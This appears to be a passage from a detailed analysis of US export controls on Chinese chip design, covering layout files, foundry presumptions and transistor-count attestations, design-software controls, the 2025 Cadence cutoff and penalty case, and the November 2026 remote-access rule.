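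Counting the software's price anyway would probably not change the result. If the layout file were worth what it cost to produce, a $100 million software bill would be about 14 percent of the value of the $725 million design that Reinsch and Junusova cite. A lower threshold would not help either. BIS has set the threshold at zero for some chipmaking machines, including certain ones that contain a US-origin chip, but even a zero threshold requires some American content, and a layout file may have none.

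The foreign direct product rule avoids the calculation altogether. One listed program is enough, even if it was a tiny part of the budget.

### Is ordinary design software on the list?

The whole arrangement depends on design software falling under one of the 27 codes. EAR99 is not among them.

UC San Diego tells its researchers that "EDA software is EAR99". If that were true of all EDA software, a Chinese company could design an AI processor with standard American programs and the layout file would be outside paragraph (h). The license requirement would then apply to almost nothing.

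The university's statement is too broad. Entry 3D991 covers software specially designed for developing, producing or using a range of ordinary electronic parts, according to the copy of the control list on the website Base. BIS controls it for anti-terrorism reasons only, which is one of the lightest controls on the list. The vendors put their main chip-design products there:

- A Cadence blog post gives 3D991 as the code for EDA software up through tape-out.
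- Siemens' *Export Control Classification of Software products* gives the same code for Calibre, its program for checking finished layouts.
- Ansys' *Export Control Compliance* labels the company's products EAR99 by default but makes an exception for a list of programs, including the chip-analysis tools RedHawk and Totem, which are 3D991.

Ansys is the most useful of these examples because it classifies its products as EAR99 by default but puts its chip tools under a listed code. A vendor has no obvious reason to choose a listed code if EAR99 would apply.

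BIS classifies the software the same way. In its *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (July 2025), BIS penalized the company for sales to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The order's schedule lists 17 sales of EDA software, 15 classified under 3D991 alone and two under a mixture of 3D991 and EAR99. BIS also used these codes in May 2025, when it told Cadence that it needed a license to supply EDA software and technology under 3D991 and 3E991 if a party was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). BIS withdrew that requirement on July 2, according to TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice* (2025).

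Some EDA products are EAR99, but the main programs for designing a chip are not. The error probably matters little for UC San Diego, because letting a foreign student in the United States see source code counts as an export, but letting one see object code, the compiled form in which vendors normally ship their programs, does not. The PDK is the bigger concern for a campus.

The list of 27 leaves out 3D006, the entry for gate-all-around design software, and 3D003, under which Siemens classifies the version of Calibre for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. As a result, lightly controlled design software triggers paragraph (h), but some of the most tightly controlled software does not. This probably makes no practical difference, because a designer who uses a 3D006 program for one step will almost certainly use 3D991 programs for others.

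US-origin software is subject to the EAR wherever it is and however the designer got it, so old and pirated copies count. Running the program on a vendor's server doesn't avoid the rule either. The ESD Alliance points out that offering software as a service is not inherently an export, but that creating technology with it may still be controlled.

The EAR exclude published software from their scope, so an open-source design program does not count even if American engineers wrote all of it.

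### A design made without US software

Suppose the Shanghai company redesigns its faster chip, with a TPP of 5,120, using only Chinese programs, and suppose those programs are good enough.

The firm would also have to check its other inputs, because the 27 codes cover technology as well as software. Cadence also sells ready-made circuit blocks, and BIS classified the ones in the Cadence case under 3E991, one of the 27 codes. A PDK can also be a listed input if it is subject to the EAR, as one developed in the United States would be.

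The layout could still be subject to the EAR if the company used Chinese programs for only the last steps. If it synthesized the chip with an American program, the resulting netlist would itself be 3E001 technology subject to the EAR, and the layout would be the direct product of that netlist, whichever program drew it. The company's lawyers could then argue only that the layout might not need this particular license, because BIS described the license requirement as covering the direct product of *software* and the layout's only link would be to technology.

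If the company avoids all of these inputs, the layout file is not subject to the EAR. The company can send the file to Taiwan, or to another company in China, without a US license. General Prohibition 10 does not stop a foundry from using the file, because that prohibition covers only items subject to the EAR.

Files made from the original file may still come under US export controls. If TSMC prepares the mask data with ordinary Calibre, the result is a new file that is the direct product of 3D991 software. TSMC could pass it to a mask shop in Taiwan without a license under these controls, but would need one to send it to Shanghai.

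The chip is still subject to the EAR if TSMC's plant has essential equipment that derives from listed US technology. Because it is a 3A090.a chip, shipping it to China or to a Chinese-headquartered customer elsewhere still requires a license, and the separate presumptions for foundries still apply. The company could place the order but could not receive the chips without that license. Huawei would be worse off, because footnote 1 would also cover an ordinary phone chip from the same plant.

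| Design inputs | Factory equipment | Layout file | Finished 3A090 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed US software | US-derived | Subject to the EAR | Subject by both routes |
| No listed US software or technology | US-derived | Not subject | Subject through the factory |
| Listed US software | Not US-derived | Subject to the EAR | Subject through the design |
| No listed US software or technology | Not US-derived | Not subject | Not subject |

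The third row assumes that a chip is the direct product of the layout file it was made from. BIS seems to take a similar view, since it treated US design software and US-based equipment as separate grounds for jurisdiction in its May 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips.

A chip made by a Chinese foundry such as SMIC falls outside the last row if even one essential machine, which can be a tester, derives from listed US technology. A factory with no such machine would still be affected by US law, because BIS separately requires US citizens and companies to get a license before they support advanced chip production in China, including with items that are not subject to the EAR.

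A designer in the second row would also have trouble proving it. The GDSII format has no field for the program that drew the layout. BIS's model certificate is for stating that an item would be subject to the EAR in certain transactions, and there is no equivalent for stating that it would not. A foundry would have to rely on the customer's word and its own knowledge of which programs work with its PDK. If BIS disagreed, it could notify the foundry that the item was subject to the EAR, even orally, as long as written notice followed within two working days.

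## What foundries must check before they ship a chip

BIS has moved much of the checking to foundries like TSMC, because they depend on American machines and customers, which gives it leverage it mostly lacks over a designer in Shanghai. In 2022 it only advised foundries to compare new layout files with old ones. Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that almost any modern logic chip is a controlled AI chip until a company that BIS trusts vouches for it.

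### Comparing new files with old ones

On August 16, 2022, about seven weeks before it announced the license requirement for Chinese layout files, BIS (2022) answered a question about customers on the Entity List. It advised that a foundry that knows a listed company is using a third party to hide its involvement should refuse the order or apply for a license and disclose everything it knows. To find such cases, foundries "should consider screening" the GDSII files they receive against their library of earlier designs. If a new customer's file resembles one from a listed company, that is a red flag, a warning sign the foundry has to resolve before it goes ahead.

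BIS considered the comparison especially important for foundries outside the United States when the listed company was in Russia or Belarus, or when a foreign direct product rule applied to the company or the chip. Such a rule already applied to Huawei.

The advice does not include a method for comparing layout files. The crudest method is to compare checksums, but a front company can defeat this by renaming a single cell. A better method is to overlay the two layouts, layer by layer, and keep the areas that appear in just one of them. No areas remain if the files differ only in names and labels, and only a few small ones remain if someone has added a logo or made a small correction. This would catch a listed company that resubmits a finished design under another firm's name, which is tempting when the design cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

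Comparing the shapes in a new layout with those in archived layouts would catch little beyond direct copies. If a front company runs the same netlist through placement and routing again, the software moves the cells and redraws the wires, so almost every shape changes while the circuit stays the same. The foundry could extract and compare the circuits instead, but doing that for every new chip against a whole archive is a much bigger job. It would also produce false alarms, because unrelated customers use the same standard cells, memory blocks and Arm cores.

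Comparing layouts also won't identify a listed company whose earlier chips were made elsewhere or whose design is new, because the foundry has no earlier layout to match. The comparison can only suggest who drew a layout, so an AI processor from an unlisted designer would pass, however fast it was.

### Why BIS stopped relying on the customer's figures

In October 2023 BIS added warning signs about the chip itself. Under Red Flag 19, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably needed a license, whatever performance the customer claimed. The foundry had to investigate, and if it could not settle the question, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

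By January 2025 BIS had concluded that the 50-billion-transistor red flag was not enough. In what lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, BIS (2025) explained that chips with fewer transistors can meet the 3A090 thresholds, and the red flag did not help foundries catch them. BIS also noted that a customer could order a die just under the limit and have a packaging company build it into something faster. For example, two dies with 49 billion transistors each make a 98-billion-transistor package, which a foundry that ships bare wafers never sees.

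Layout files turned out to be a poor way for foundries to check a chip's performance. BIS understood that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file, and it acknowledged that performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway. This weakens the 2022 advice somewhat, because a foundry barred from analyzing a file may be unable to screen it.

BIS therefore chose two criteria that companies in the supply chain can verify. The foundry knows the manufacturing process because it runs it, and the foundry and the packager can together work out the number of transistors. The agency said the risk of false figures was "not hypothetical" and described persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A few months earlier, a chip that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo had been found in a Huawei AI processor.

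### The presumption

The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It covers logic chips that a foundry makes with a process of 16/14 nanometers or finer, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which also count toward performance density. Foundries have sold such processes for about a decade, so the rule covers most recent phone processors as well as AI chips.

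When a foundry or an OSAT company wants to export, re-export or transfer one of these chips, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centers. The data center presumption keeps a customer from avoiding the entry by calling a slower AI processor a car chip.

The customer's own figures do not rebut the presumption. BIS does not allow the foundry to rely on a Chinese designer's data sheet, even if it accurately shows a TPP of 100.

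The presumption applies when a foundry or packager ships the chip, not when the designer sends the layout file. Whether the designer needs a license for the file still depends on the chip's real performance. The Shanghai company could therefore send TSMC the layout of a slow car chip without a license, but TSMC might then need a license to ship the chips back. The presumption also does not apply to products that fall under the entries for computers. BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packager.

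The presumption affects only how a chip is classified, and other rules determine whether exporting it requires a license. BIS designed the presumption to work alongside the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips, but it never enforced that rule, so the presumption had much less force than planned. A foundry that failed to overcome it still needed a license to ship to China or to a Chinese-headquartered customer elsewhere. Under these controls, the foundry could ship without a license to an apparently independent company in Malaysia, even though a Chinese buyer might set up such a company as a front.

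### Designers that BIS trusts

A foundry can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".

The regulations list approved designers. The first version of the list had 33 names, most of them American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Boeing and the payments company Block. The foreign companies included MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony of Japan, and Infineon and NXP in Europe. No South Korean company was on the list, and Samsung appeared only on the separate list of packagers.

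Approval lets the foundry accept the designer's figures, but it doesn't change the license requirements for the chip. If MediaTek designs a processor with a TPP of 5,120, the processor is still in 3A090.a and all the usual license requirements apply.

To join the list, a company sends BIS a request with details of its ownership, its recordkeeping and its commitment to comply. The End-User Review Committee, made up of several agencies, reviews the company's export control record, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with other companies and the export controls of its home country. The committee may also want to inspect the company's premises. A refusal does not trigger any new license requirement, because BIS did not want companies to be afraid to apply. The committee cannot accept a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reasoned that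 such a company could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

Authorized status was a temporary arrangement for everyone else in friendly countries. Until April 13, 2026, a designer had it automatically if it met these conditions:

- its headquarters were in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which contain US allies and partners;
- it was not located in Macau or a D:5 country and had no ultimate parent there;
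- it had agreed to give the foundry the information that the foundry must report to BIS.

These countries and Taiwan account for the vast majority of the foundries' revenue, so most customers could carry on as before.

Under the 2025 text, a designer has authorized status after April 13, 2026 only if it has also applied for approval, and that status ends 180 days after the application. A company that applied on April 14 would have lost it on October 11. The rule does not extend the status if the committee is slow, so a designer can do everything correctly and still lose its status while its application is pending.

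### Counting transistors without opening the file

A chip from a designer with no status can still avoid the presumption if it has few enough transistors and either the foundry or an approved OSAT company packages it and attests to the number of transistors in the finished package. A foundry can do this packaging anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS put 24 companies on its first list of approved packagers, including ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, and the foundries TSMC and Samsung.

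The limit depends on the year of shipment and on whether the package contains HBM.

| Shipment completed in | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | under 30 billion | under 30 billion |
| 2027 | under 30 billion | under 35 billion |
| 2029 or later | under 30 billion | under 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028. BIS presumably meant the limit of 35 billion transistors to last until the next increase, but a cautious foundry would ask BIS to confirm. A processor with 33 billion transistors and no HBM is over the limit if it ships in December 2026, but not if it ships a month later.

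Nobody actually counts the transistors. For each die, the rule uses an approximation:

approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter × area of the die in square millimeters

The company making the attestation then adds up the transistor counts of the dies in the package. A foundry knows the area and transistor density of a die it made, so it can do the calculation without analyzing the customer's confidential layout. Because the count depends on area, the rule effectively limits area for a given process. 30 billion transistors correspond to 300 mm² on a process that fits 100 million transistors in a square millimeter, roughly what a 7-nanometer process offers, and to 150 mm² on a process twice as dense.

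The approximated transistor count is a poor match for the 3A090 thresholds in some cases. For example, the Shanghai company's slower chip falls under 3A090.a if the company designed it for data centers. But its 250 mm² die, made on the 7-nanometer process, has an approximated count of 25 billion transistors, so an attestation would remove the presumption of control even if 3A090.a covers the chip.

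If the company takes the chip out of 3A090 by spreading the same circuits over slightly more than 500 mm², the approximated count rises to just over 50 billion, and the foundry must presume the chip is controlled anyway.

BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is probably right for the largest processors, but the density threshold exists because several small chips can do the work of a large one. The transistor count includes all the dies in one package but not those in other packages on the same circuit board. A foundry that knows a small chip is in 3A090.a still needs any license that applies to it, regardless of the transistor count. The risk is that a foundry that doesn't know has less reason to ask, because the presumption no longer applies.

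### The form and the quarterly report

A foundry that relies on a designer's authorized status has to find out who the designer is. BIS supplied a "know your customer" form for checking whether the designer is a legitimate business and whether any party to the deal is on the US government's screening lists. The form also covers familiar signs of diversion, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag, which it must investigate before proceeding. BIS describes the questions as good practice and warns that they do not cover everything a foundry should check.

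The foundry sends the completed form to BIS in a quarterly report. The report also gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and lists the chips that fall under 3A090.a or are presumed to, with product names, quantities and any model numbers the foundry knows. The first report covered January 31 to April 30, 2025, and was due on May 31. Later reports have been due a month after each quarter ends.

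BIS gave the reporting duty to foundries because only a few companies can make these chips, while many design and package them. Foundries do not have to send this report for approved designers, whom the government has already vetted, or for chips that escape the presumption on transistor count alone. BIS would therefore have learned nothing from the report about a shell company that kept its chips under 30 billion transistors.

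BIS expected the rule to add only 375 license applications a year, so it evidently thought most orders would overcome the presumption.

### A phone chip and an accelerator

Suppose TSMC receives two designs for a process that fits 200 million transistors in a square millimeter. One is a phone processor on a single 100 mm² die, with an approximated transistor count of 20 billion. The other is an AI accelerator made of two 125 mm² logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each logic die counts as 25 billion transistors, so the package has at least 50 billion.

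In October 2026, the presumption would have applied at first to both a phone chip and an accelerator, because both are logic chips made on an advanced process.

If MediaTek designed the phone chip and the accelerator, TSMC can accept MediaTek's figures for them. The phone chip is outside 3A090 if its performance is below the thresholds, or if MediaTek designed it only for phones and its TPP is under 4,800. The accelerator probably falls under 3A090.a based on its own specifications.

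A start-up in Seoul has a phone chip with 20 billion transistors, but it is not on the approved list and has not applied. TSMC can remove the presumption by packaging the chip in Taiwan and attesting to the transistor count, and ASE could do the same. If the start-up insists on a packager that is not on BIS's list, the presumption stays, even though the chip is well under the limit.

The start-up's accelerator is over the limit now and would still be over it in 2029, even without the HBM, so no packager can help. The company has to apply for approval, which gives it 180 days of authorized status in the meantime. If it doesn't apply, TSMC must treat the accelerator as a 3A090.a chip. TSMC could still send it to Seoul, because the advanced computing controls do not require a license for South Korea, but would need one for China.

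The accelerator also shows why BIS cares so much about packaging. Each of its two dies has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the customer had collected bare wafers and sent them elsewhere for packaging, TSMC would have seen only an order for a 25-billion-transistor chip.

### What changed on November 19, 2026

The *Addressing Remote Access* rule is mostly about data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The BIS press release does not mention foundries, but the rule stopped many designers from using the transistor-count routes.

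*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the South Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, reports that this change applies to designers located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country. An attestation from the foundry or an approved packager can no longer overcome the presumption for these designers' chips, so the foundry must rely on the designer's status.

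The stated target is a Chinese-funded company in Southeast Asia that splits its AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The Shanghai company's slower chip has an estimated 25 billion transistors, so such a scheme was possible, at least by transistor count.

It is unclear whether the change covers designers in every D:4 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has placed Israel in both D:4 and A:6, and the license requirement for chips has exempted D:4 countries that are also in A:6. BIS says in its summary that the change affects designers in places that "face a license requirement", which would exclude Israeli designers. A literal reading of the newspaper's list would include them.

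BIS changed the presumption and also began requiring a license for advanced chips going to the five added countries, so a chip presumed to fall under 3A090.a can no longer go to an ordinary customer in Malaysia without a license. The table shows how the rules apply to designers that have not applied for approval, apart from MediaTek.

| Designer | Phone chip before the change | Phone chip now | Accelerator now |
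|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek (approved) | Own figures decide | Own figures decide | Own figures decide |
| Start-up in Seoul | Attestation removes presumption | Attestation removes presumption | Presumption stands |
| Company in Kuala Lumpur | Attestation removes presumption | Presumption stands | Presumption stands |
| Company in Shanghai | Attestation removes presumption | Presumption stands | Presumption stands |

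Although the companies in Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai have the same entries, only the Malaysian company can apply for approval as long as BIS keeps the 2025 ban on applicants from D:5 countries. A foreign foundry would therefore need a license to send the Shanghai company even an ordinary phone processor made on a 16/14-nanometer or finer process. License applications for Chinese-headquartered customers face a presumption of denial, so the 2025 change affects far more of China's chip designers than the 2022 requirement for layout files, which applies only to advanced computing chips.

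### Third-country designers and their suppliers

A genuine Malaysian designer with no Chinese owner loses the most relative to the risk it poses. Malaysia was not among the qualifying countries, so the designer could never get authorized status and depended on the transistor count. Now it has to go through the committee or have its phone chip treated as an AI accelerator. According to 이, small and medium-sized designers without approval were the main users of the attestation routes. They are also the least likely to have an export control department that can prepare an application.

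The new license requirement depends on where the chips are going. TSMC could apparently send the chips to a phone assembler in Taiwan without a license under these controls, but it would need one to send them to the designer's own warehouse in Kuala Lumpur.

Packaging in Malaysia has become harder for the same designer. BIS kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies send advanced chips for production work to private firms outside Macau and the D:5 countries, if the recipient has no parent in those places. Under the 2025 conditions, 3A090.a chips qualify only if their designer is approved or authorized. TSMC could therefore use the exception to send Nvidia's dies to a Malaysian packager, but not to send a phone chip by an unapproved designer from the packager's own city.

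Malaysia's KESM Industries is on the first list of approved packagers. Its attestation still works for a Taiwanese or South Korean customer's chip, but no longer for a Malaysian customer's. Likewise, the attestation of Brazil's HT Micron no longer works for a Brazilian customer's chip.

South Korean designers can still use the transistor-count routes unless their ultimate parent is in one of the affected countries. The burden in South Korea falls on companies that manufacture for others. Samsung runs a foundry that competes for orders from smaller foreign designers, and five more Korean companies are on the packager list: Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Until November, any of these companies could confirm that a Singaporean customer's chip had few enough transistors and ship it. Now the customer needs approval from the US government, or the exporter may need a license.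 Some customers may therefore choose a less advanced process, where the presumption doesn't apply, or give up on using a Korean supplier, although a Taiwanese supplier would face the same restriction.

Under the rule, a foundry still has to find out who really owns its customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary says that foreign foundries must look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control to comply with the new data-center restrictions. The presumption depends on location and the ultimate parent. A front company that registers in Japan and hides its Chinese parent is outside the named countries, and a foundry can still ship its small chips on the basis of an attestation.

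### Comments from industry

The 2025 rule was partly a response to companies that, in comments on the earlier controls, had asked BIS for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the performance thresholds. BIS issued what it called "bright-line rules". A transistor limit gives a foundry more certainty than a general instruction to be suspicious, but the resulting presumption also covers a great many chips with no connection to AI.

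BIS issued both the 2025 and 2026 rules as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered comments on them. The comment period for the 2025 rule ended on March 14, 2025. A House member has called for BIS to enforce the foundry checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

The comment period for the November 2026 changes runs until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises designers, foundries and packagers to work out how the rule affects their contracts and customer checks, and to consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations. BIS allowed a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect. This does not cover wafers still in production for Malaysian or Singaporean customers, and a chip can spend months in the factory before it ships.

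## Controls on the design software itself

The license requirement for layout files and the foundry checks apply after an engineer has designed a chip. BIS also restricts who may have the software used to design chips.

A control on design software falls on the vendor, usually an American company with a lot to lose from breaking US law. The foreign direct product rule leaves the vendor free to sell and puts the burden on the chip designer and the foundry. A rule about the software's output can single out AI processors, because an engineer can calculate a design's performance. The software itself has no comparable measure, because the same placement tool can lay out an AI processor or a washing-machine controller. BIS has therefore mostly restricted design software according to the type of chip it suits, who is buying it, or where a foundry will make the chip. For a few weeks in 2025, it dropped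 these distinctions and restricted access to the software for nearly everyone in China.

### Software for the newest transistors

Most advanced chips of the past decade use FinFETs, transistors in which the gate that switches the current wraps around three sides of an upright fin of silicon. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the silicon completely, which reduces leakage and lets manufacturers keep shrinking the transistor.

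On August 12, 2022, BIS established controls on four technologies that it considered emerging and foundational, including ECAD software for gate-all-around chips, according to DIGITIMES. The software entry, 3D006, took effect in October, after an industry comment period. It covers programs specially designed for such chips if they turn a register-level description, such as one in Verilog, into a GDSII file or its equivalent. It also covers programs that optimize such a chip's power or timing.

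The control follows a decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries, by the ESD Alliance's count, coordinate their export controls. Other members should therefore be restricting the same software, whereas they aren't expected to match most of the controls on Chinese chip design.

The entry had little effect on Chinese designers in 2022, because Samsung had started making gate-all-around chips only that June and TSMC did not follow until late 2025. It is harder to say which programs the entry covers. A placement program written for FinFET cells may also handle gate-all-around cells once the foundry supplies a suitable PDK, so vendors and officials can disagree about whether it was "specially designed" for the new transistor.

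### Packaging and multipatterning

In December 2024 BIS added controls on software for two techniques that help a chipmaker manage without the newest machines.

A company that cannot get a single large, dense chip made can join several smaller ones in a package, a technique called advanced packaging. Export control entry 3D992 includes electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software for this work, but only programs that support complex three-dimensional floorplans and run advanced simulations to find and reduce signal loss and electromagnetic interference.

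Multipatterning prints one layer of a chip in several exposures, each with its own mask, so that older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can produce finer features than they could in one exposure. Entry 3D993 covers chip-design (ECAD) software for chips made this way, as well as computational lithography software, which alters the shapes on a mask to make up for the way light blurs them. Earlier controls covered computational lithography only for extreme-ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind. BIS was concerned that uncontrolled programs could let DUV machines print features smaller than 40 nanometers.

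The multipatterning entry, 3D993, could arguably cover every program used to design chips on 7-nanometer processes. Those chips commonly need multipatterning, and the software that routes their wires has to know which wires can share a mask. BIS seems to read the entry more narrowly, since its May 2025 letters to the vendors covered 3D991, the code for ordinary design software.

Companies had to comply with the new entries from December 31, 2024. To avoid disrupting older factories, BIS put machines that also have legitimate uses there in a parallel entry, 3B993, and decided not to require a license for them across all of China.

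### License keys

Design programs normally run only with a license key, a code from the vendor that unlocks the software for a fixed term. In the December 2024 rule, BIS stated that a key has the same classification as the program it unlocks. A vendor that needs an export license to send a customer the program also needs one to send the key, even if the customer installed the program years ago.

Without this ruling, a new restriction would do little to a company that already had the software. Suppose BIS puts a Chinese chip designer on the Entity List in March, and the company's keys expire in December. The vendor needs a license to send new keys, and without one the company's engineers lose access to the program when the old keys expire. An existing BIS license to export a program also covers its keys until the license expires, but it does not cover upgrades.

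BIS called the ruling a clarification and applied it immediately, without the extra weeks it allowed for the new software entries. BIS left its older policies in place for keys that switch on dormant features in a program the customer already uses. The ruling does not affect pirated copies, which run without a key from the vendor.

### Chips that a Chinese factory will make

Section 744.23 of the EAR, which BIS created in October 2022 and has revised since, restricts ordinary design software according to its use. According to the ESD Alliance's June 2026 briefing, a supplier needs a license for any ECAD software subject to the EAR if the supplier knows someone will use it to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The same rule applies to TCAD (technology computer-aided design) software, which simulates how a factory forms a transistor and how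 the transistor behaves. For logic chips, "advanced-node" means a 16/14-nanometer process or finer, or non-planar transistors.

The clause has no performance threshold and does not depend on the program's code, so even an EAR99 program counts.

A companion clause covers software in category 3 of the control list, which includes 3D991. The supplier needs a license if it knows the chips are for a Chinese factory but does not know whether that factory makes advanced-node chips. Another clause covers listed software for developing or producing certain chipmaking equipment in China.

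In December 2024 BIS explained that the part of § 744.23 on layout files is meant, for example, to stop a company in China from sending its designs to a logic foundry in a third country. The ECAD clause covers having the chips made in China instead. The table applies both provisions to the Shanghai company's 7-nanometer chips, assuming the company is not on the Entity List and uses ordinary 3D991 software.

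| Chip | Foundry | ECAD clause covers the software | Layout file needs a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | TSMC | No | No |
| Phone processor | SMIC | Yes | No |
| AI processor, TPP 5,120 | TSMC | No | Yes |
| AI processor, TPP 5,120 | SMIC | Yes | Yes, in BIS's view |

A phone processor to be made by SMIC is an unusual case. The chip's designer can create the layout and send SMIC the file without a license, but Cadence needs a license to supply the design software if it knows SMIC will make the chip.

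A vendor can sometimes tell that a customer is designing a chip for SMIC. The customer must use SMIC's process design kit (PDK), and it may ask the vendor for help when the software and the kit do not work well together. But a license key usually unlocks the software for any project, so a customer that buys it for a chip at TSMC can use it on the next chip for SMIC without telling the vendor. The EAR's broad definition of knowledge would cover a vendor that ignored obvious signs, but not one that the customer had deceived.

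### The cutoff of May to July 2025

Before May 2025, an ordinary Chinese designer working on an older chip, or on one to be made by TSMC, could usually buy standard American design software without a license. On May 23, BIS sent Cadence an "is informed" letter, which the agency can use to impose a license requirement on one company without publishing a rule. The letter required Cadence to get a license to supply software under 3D991, or related technology under 3E991, if any party to the transaction was in China. Siemens received a similar notice, and Synopsys disclosed on May 29 that it had received a letter too.

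The requirement applied regardless of the chip's performance, the foundry or the final use, so it applied equally to designers of washing-machine controllers and designers of AI processors. Existing customers were affected too, because the ruling on keys meant that vendors could not renew 3D991 software for them without a license.

Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and accept no new orders, and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year. Cadence's shares had already closed about 11 percent lower and Synopsys's about 10 percent lower on May 28, when news of the restrictions broke. China accounted for about 12 percent of Cadence's annual revenue and 16 percent of Synopsys's.

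BIS withdrew the requirements on July 2, and the three vendors began to restore access. The withdrawal stemmed from a dispute over rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven of them, and manufacturers abroad soon ran short. American officials accused China of failing to ease the restrictions after a trade truce in May. The two governments met in London in June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated afterwards that the United States would lift its recent export measures as China approved rare-earth shipments. At the end of June, China's commerce ministry said it would approve eligible exports and the United States would cancel a series of restrictions in return.

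Chinese washing-machine chips probably posed no danger that arose in May and had passed by July. The letters were more likely meant as pressure in the rare-earth talks, although BIS may also have wanted to slow Chinese chip design. Either way, Chinese customers learned from the letters that Washington could cut off any of them at short notice, including those whose products it had never tried to restrict.

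The episode continued to hurt the vendors after the letters were withdrawn. In September 2025, Synopsys reported disappointing results from its business in ready-made circuit blocks. It said this was partly because the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China. Its shares lost more than a third of their value in a day.

On October 9, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. President Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software" from November 1. He did not define the phrase, which could have covered far more than chip-design software. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, both governments backed down, and the threatened software controls did not take effect.

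### The Cadence case

On July 28, 2025, less than four weeks after BIS withdrew the letters, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The case concerned much older sales and a rule based on who the customer was.

In February 2015, BIS put the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, on the Entity List because it believed that the university's supercomputers supported nuclear explosive activities. Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary supplied about $45 million of design hardware, software and technology to Central South CAD Center, an alias of NUDT. Some of the subsidiary's employees knew that the customer was NUDT. One told colleagues to call the customer by its alias in English and to write NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive.

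Cadence also transferred some of the technology without a license to the processor designer Phytium, which had close links to the university.

The criminal penalties came to about $118 million, including the forfeited proceeds, and BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95 million. Because the authorities credited some payments against each other, Cadence had to pay a little over $140 million in total. The company also accepted three years of probation.

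Most of the software was ordinary 3D991 software that Cadence could have sold to an unlisted Chinese company. This kind of control depends on the vendor knowing who its customer is, and in this case the people who knew who the customer was were also making the sales.

BIS's December 2024 rule gave vendors more specific red flags. One is a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed organization, particularly if the supplier used to sell similar items to that organization. Another is a new customer's request for something the supplier designed or modified for a former customer that is now listed. The supplier has to resolve either red flag before going ahead. These red flags might have drawn attention to the transfers to Phytium, but they would have added little in the case of Central South CAD Center, where employees already knew who the customer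 was.

### Software used over a network

A Chinese designer can also use a program without receiving a copy, by logging in to a server that runs it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting people abroad use it on a server the company hosts in the United States. This applies only if the users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. BIS took a similar view of rented computing power in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014.

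How the rules treat a key therefore depends on where it goes. Sending a key to a server in Shanghai is an export, but a vendor apparently exports neither the key nor the program if it keeps both in California and gives the customer only a login.

A Shanghai company might avoid the ECAD clause by designing its phone processor for SMIC on a server in California, because the program would not be exported. But the company would still have to download the layout, which would be subject to the EAR because it is on a server in the United States, whatever software produced it. Downloading the layout of an AI processor to Shanghai would export technology controlled under 3E001. Even the phone processor's layout might need a license, because § 744.23 also restricts other items subject to the EAR when the exporter knows they are for use in an advanced Chinese factory.

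Remote use therefore helps least with the designs that BIS most wants to stop. It would help an ordinary designer more during another cutoff like the one in 2025, unless the new restriction also covered hosted software.

The November 2026 rule on remote access narrows this position without entirely overturning it, according to Wiley's lawyers. It requires a license to supply advanced computing items to a data center that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster, or about 2,340 chips like the Shanghai company's faster design. BIS applied the requirement to the supply and use of the hardware and did not declare every remote login an export.

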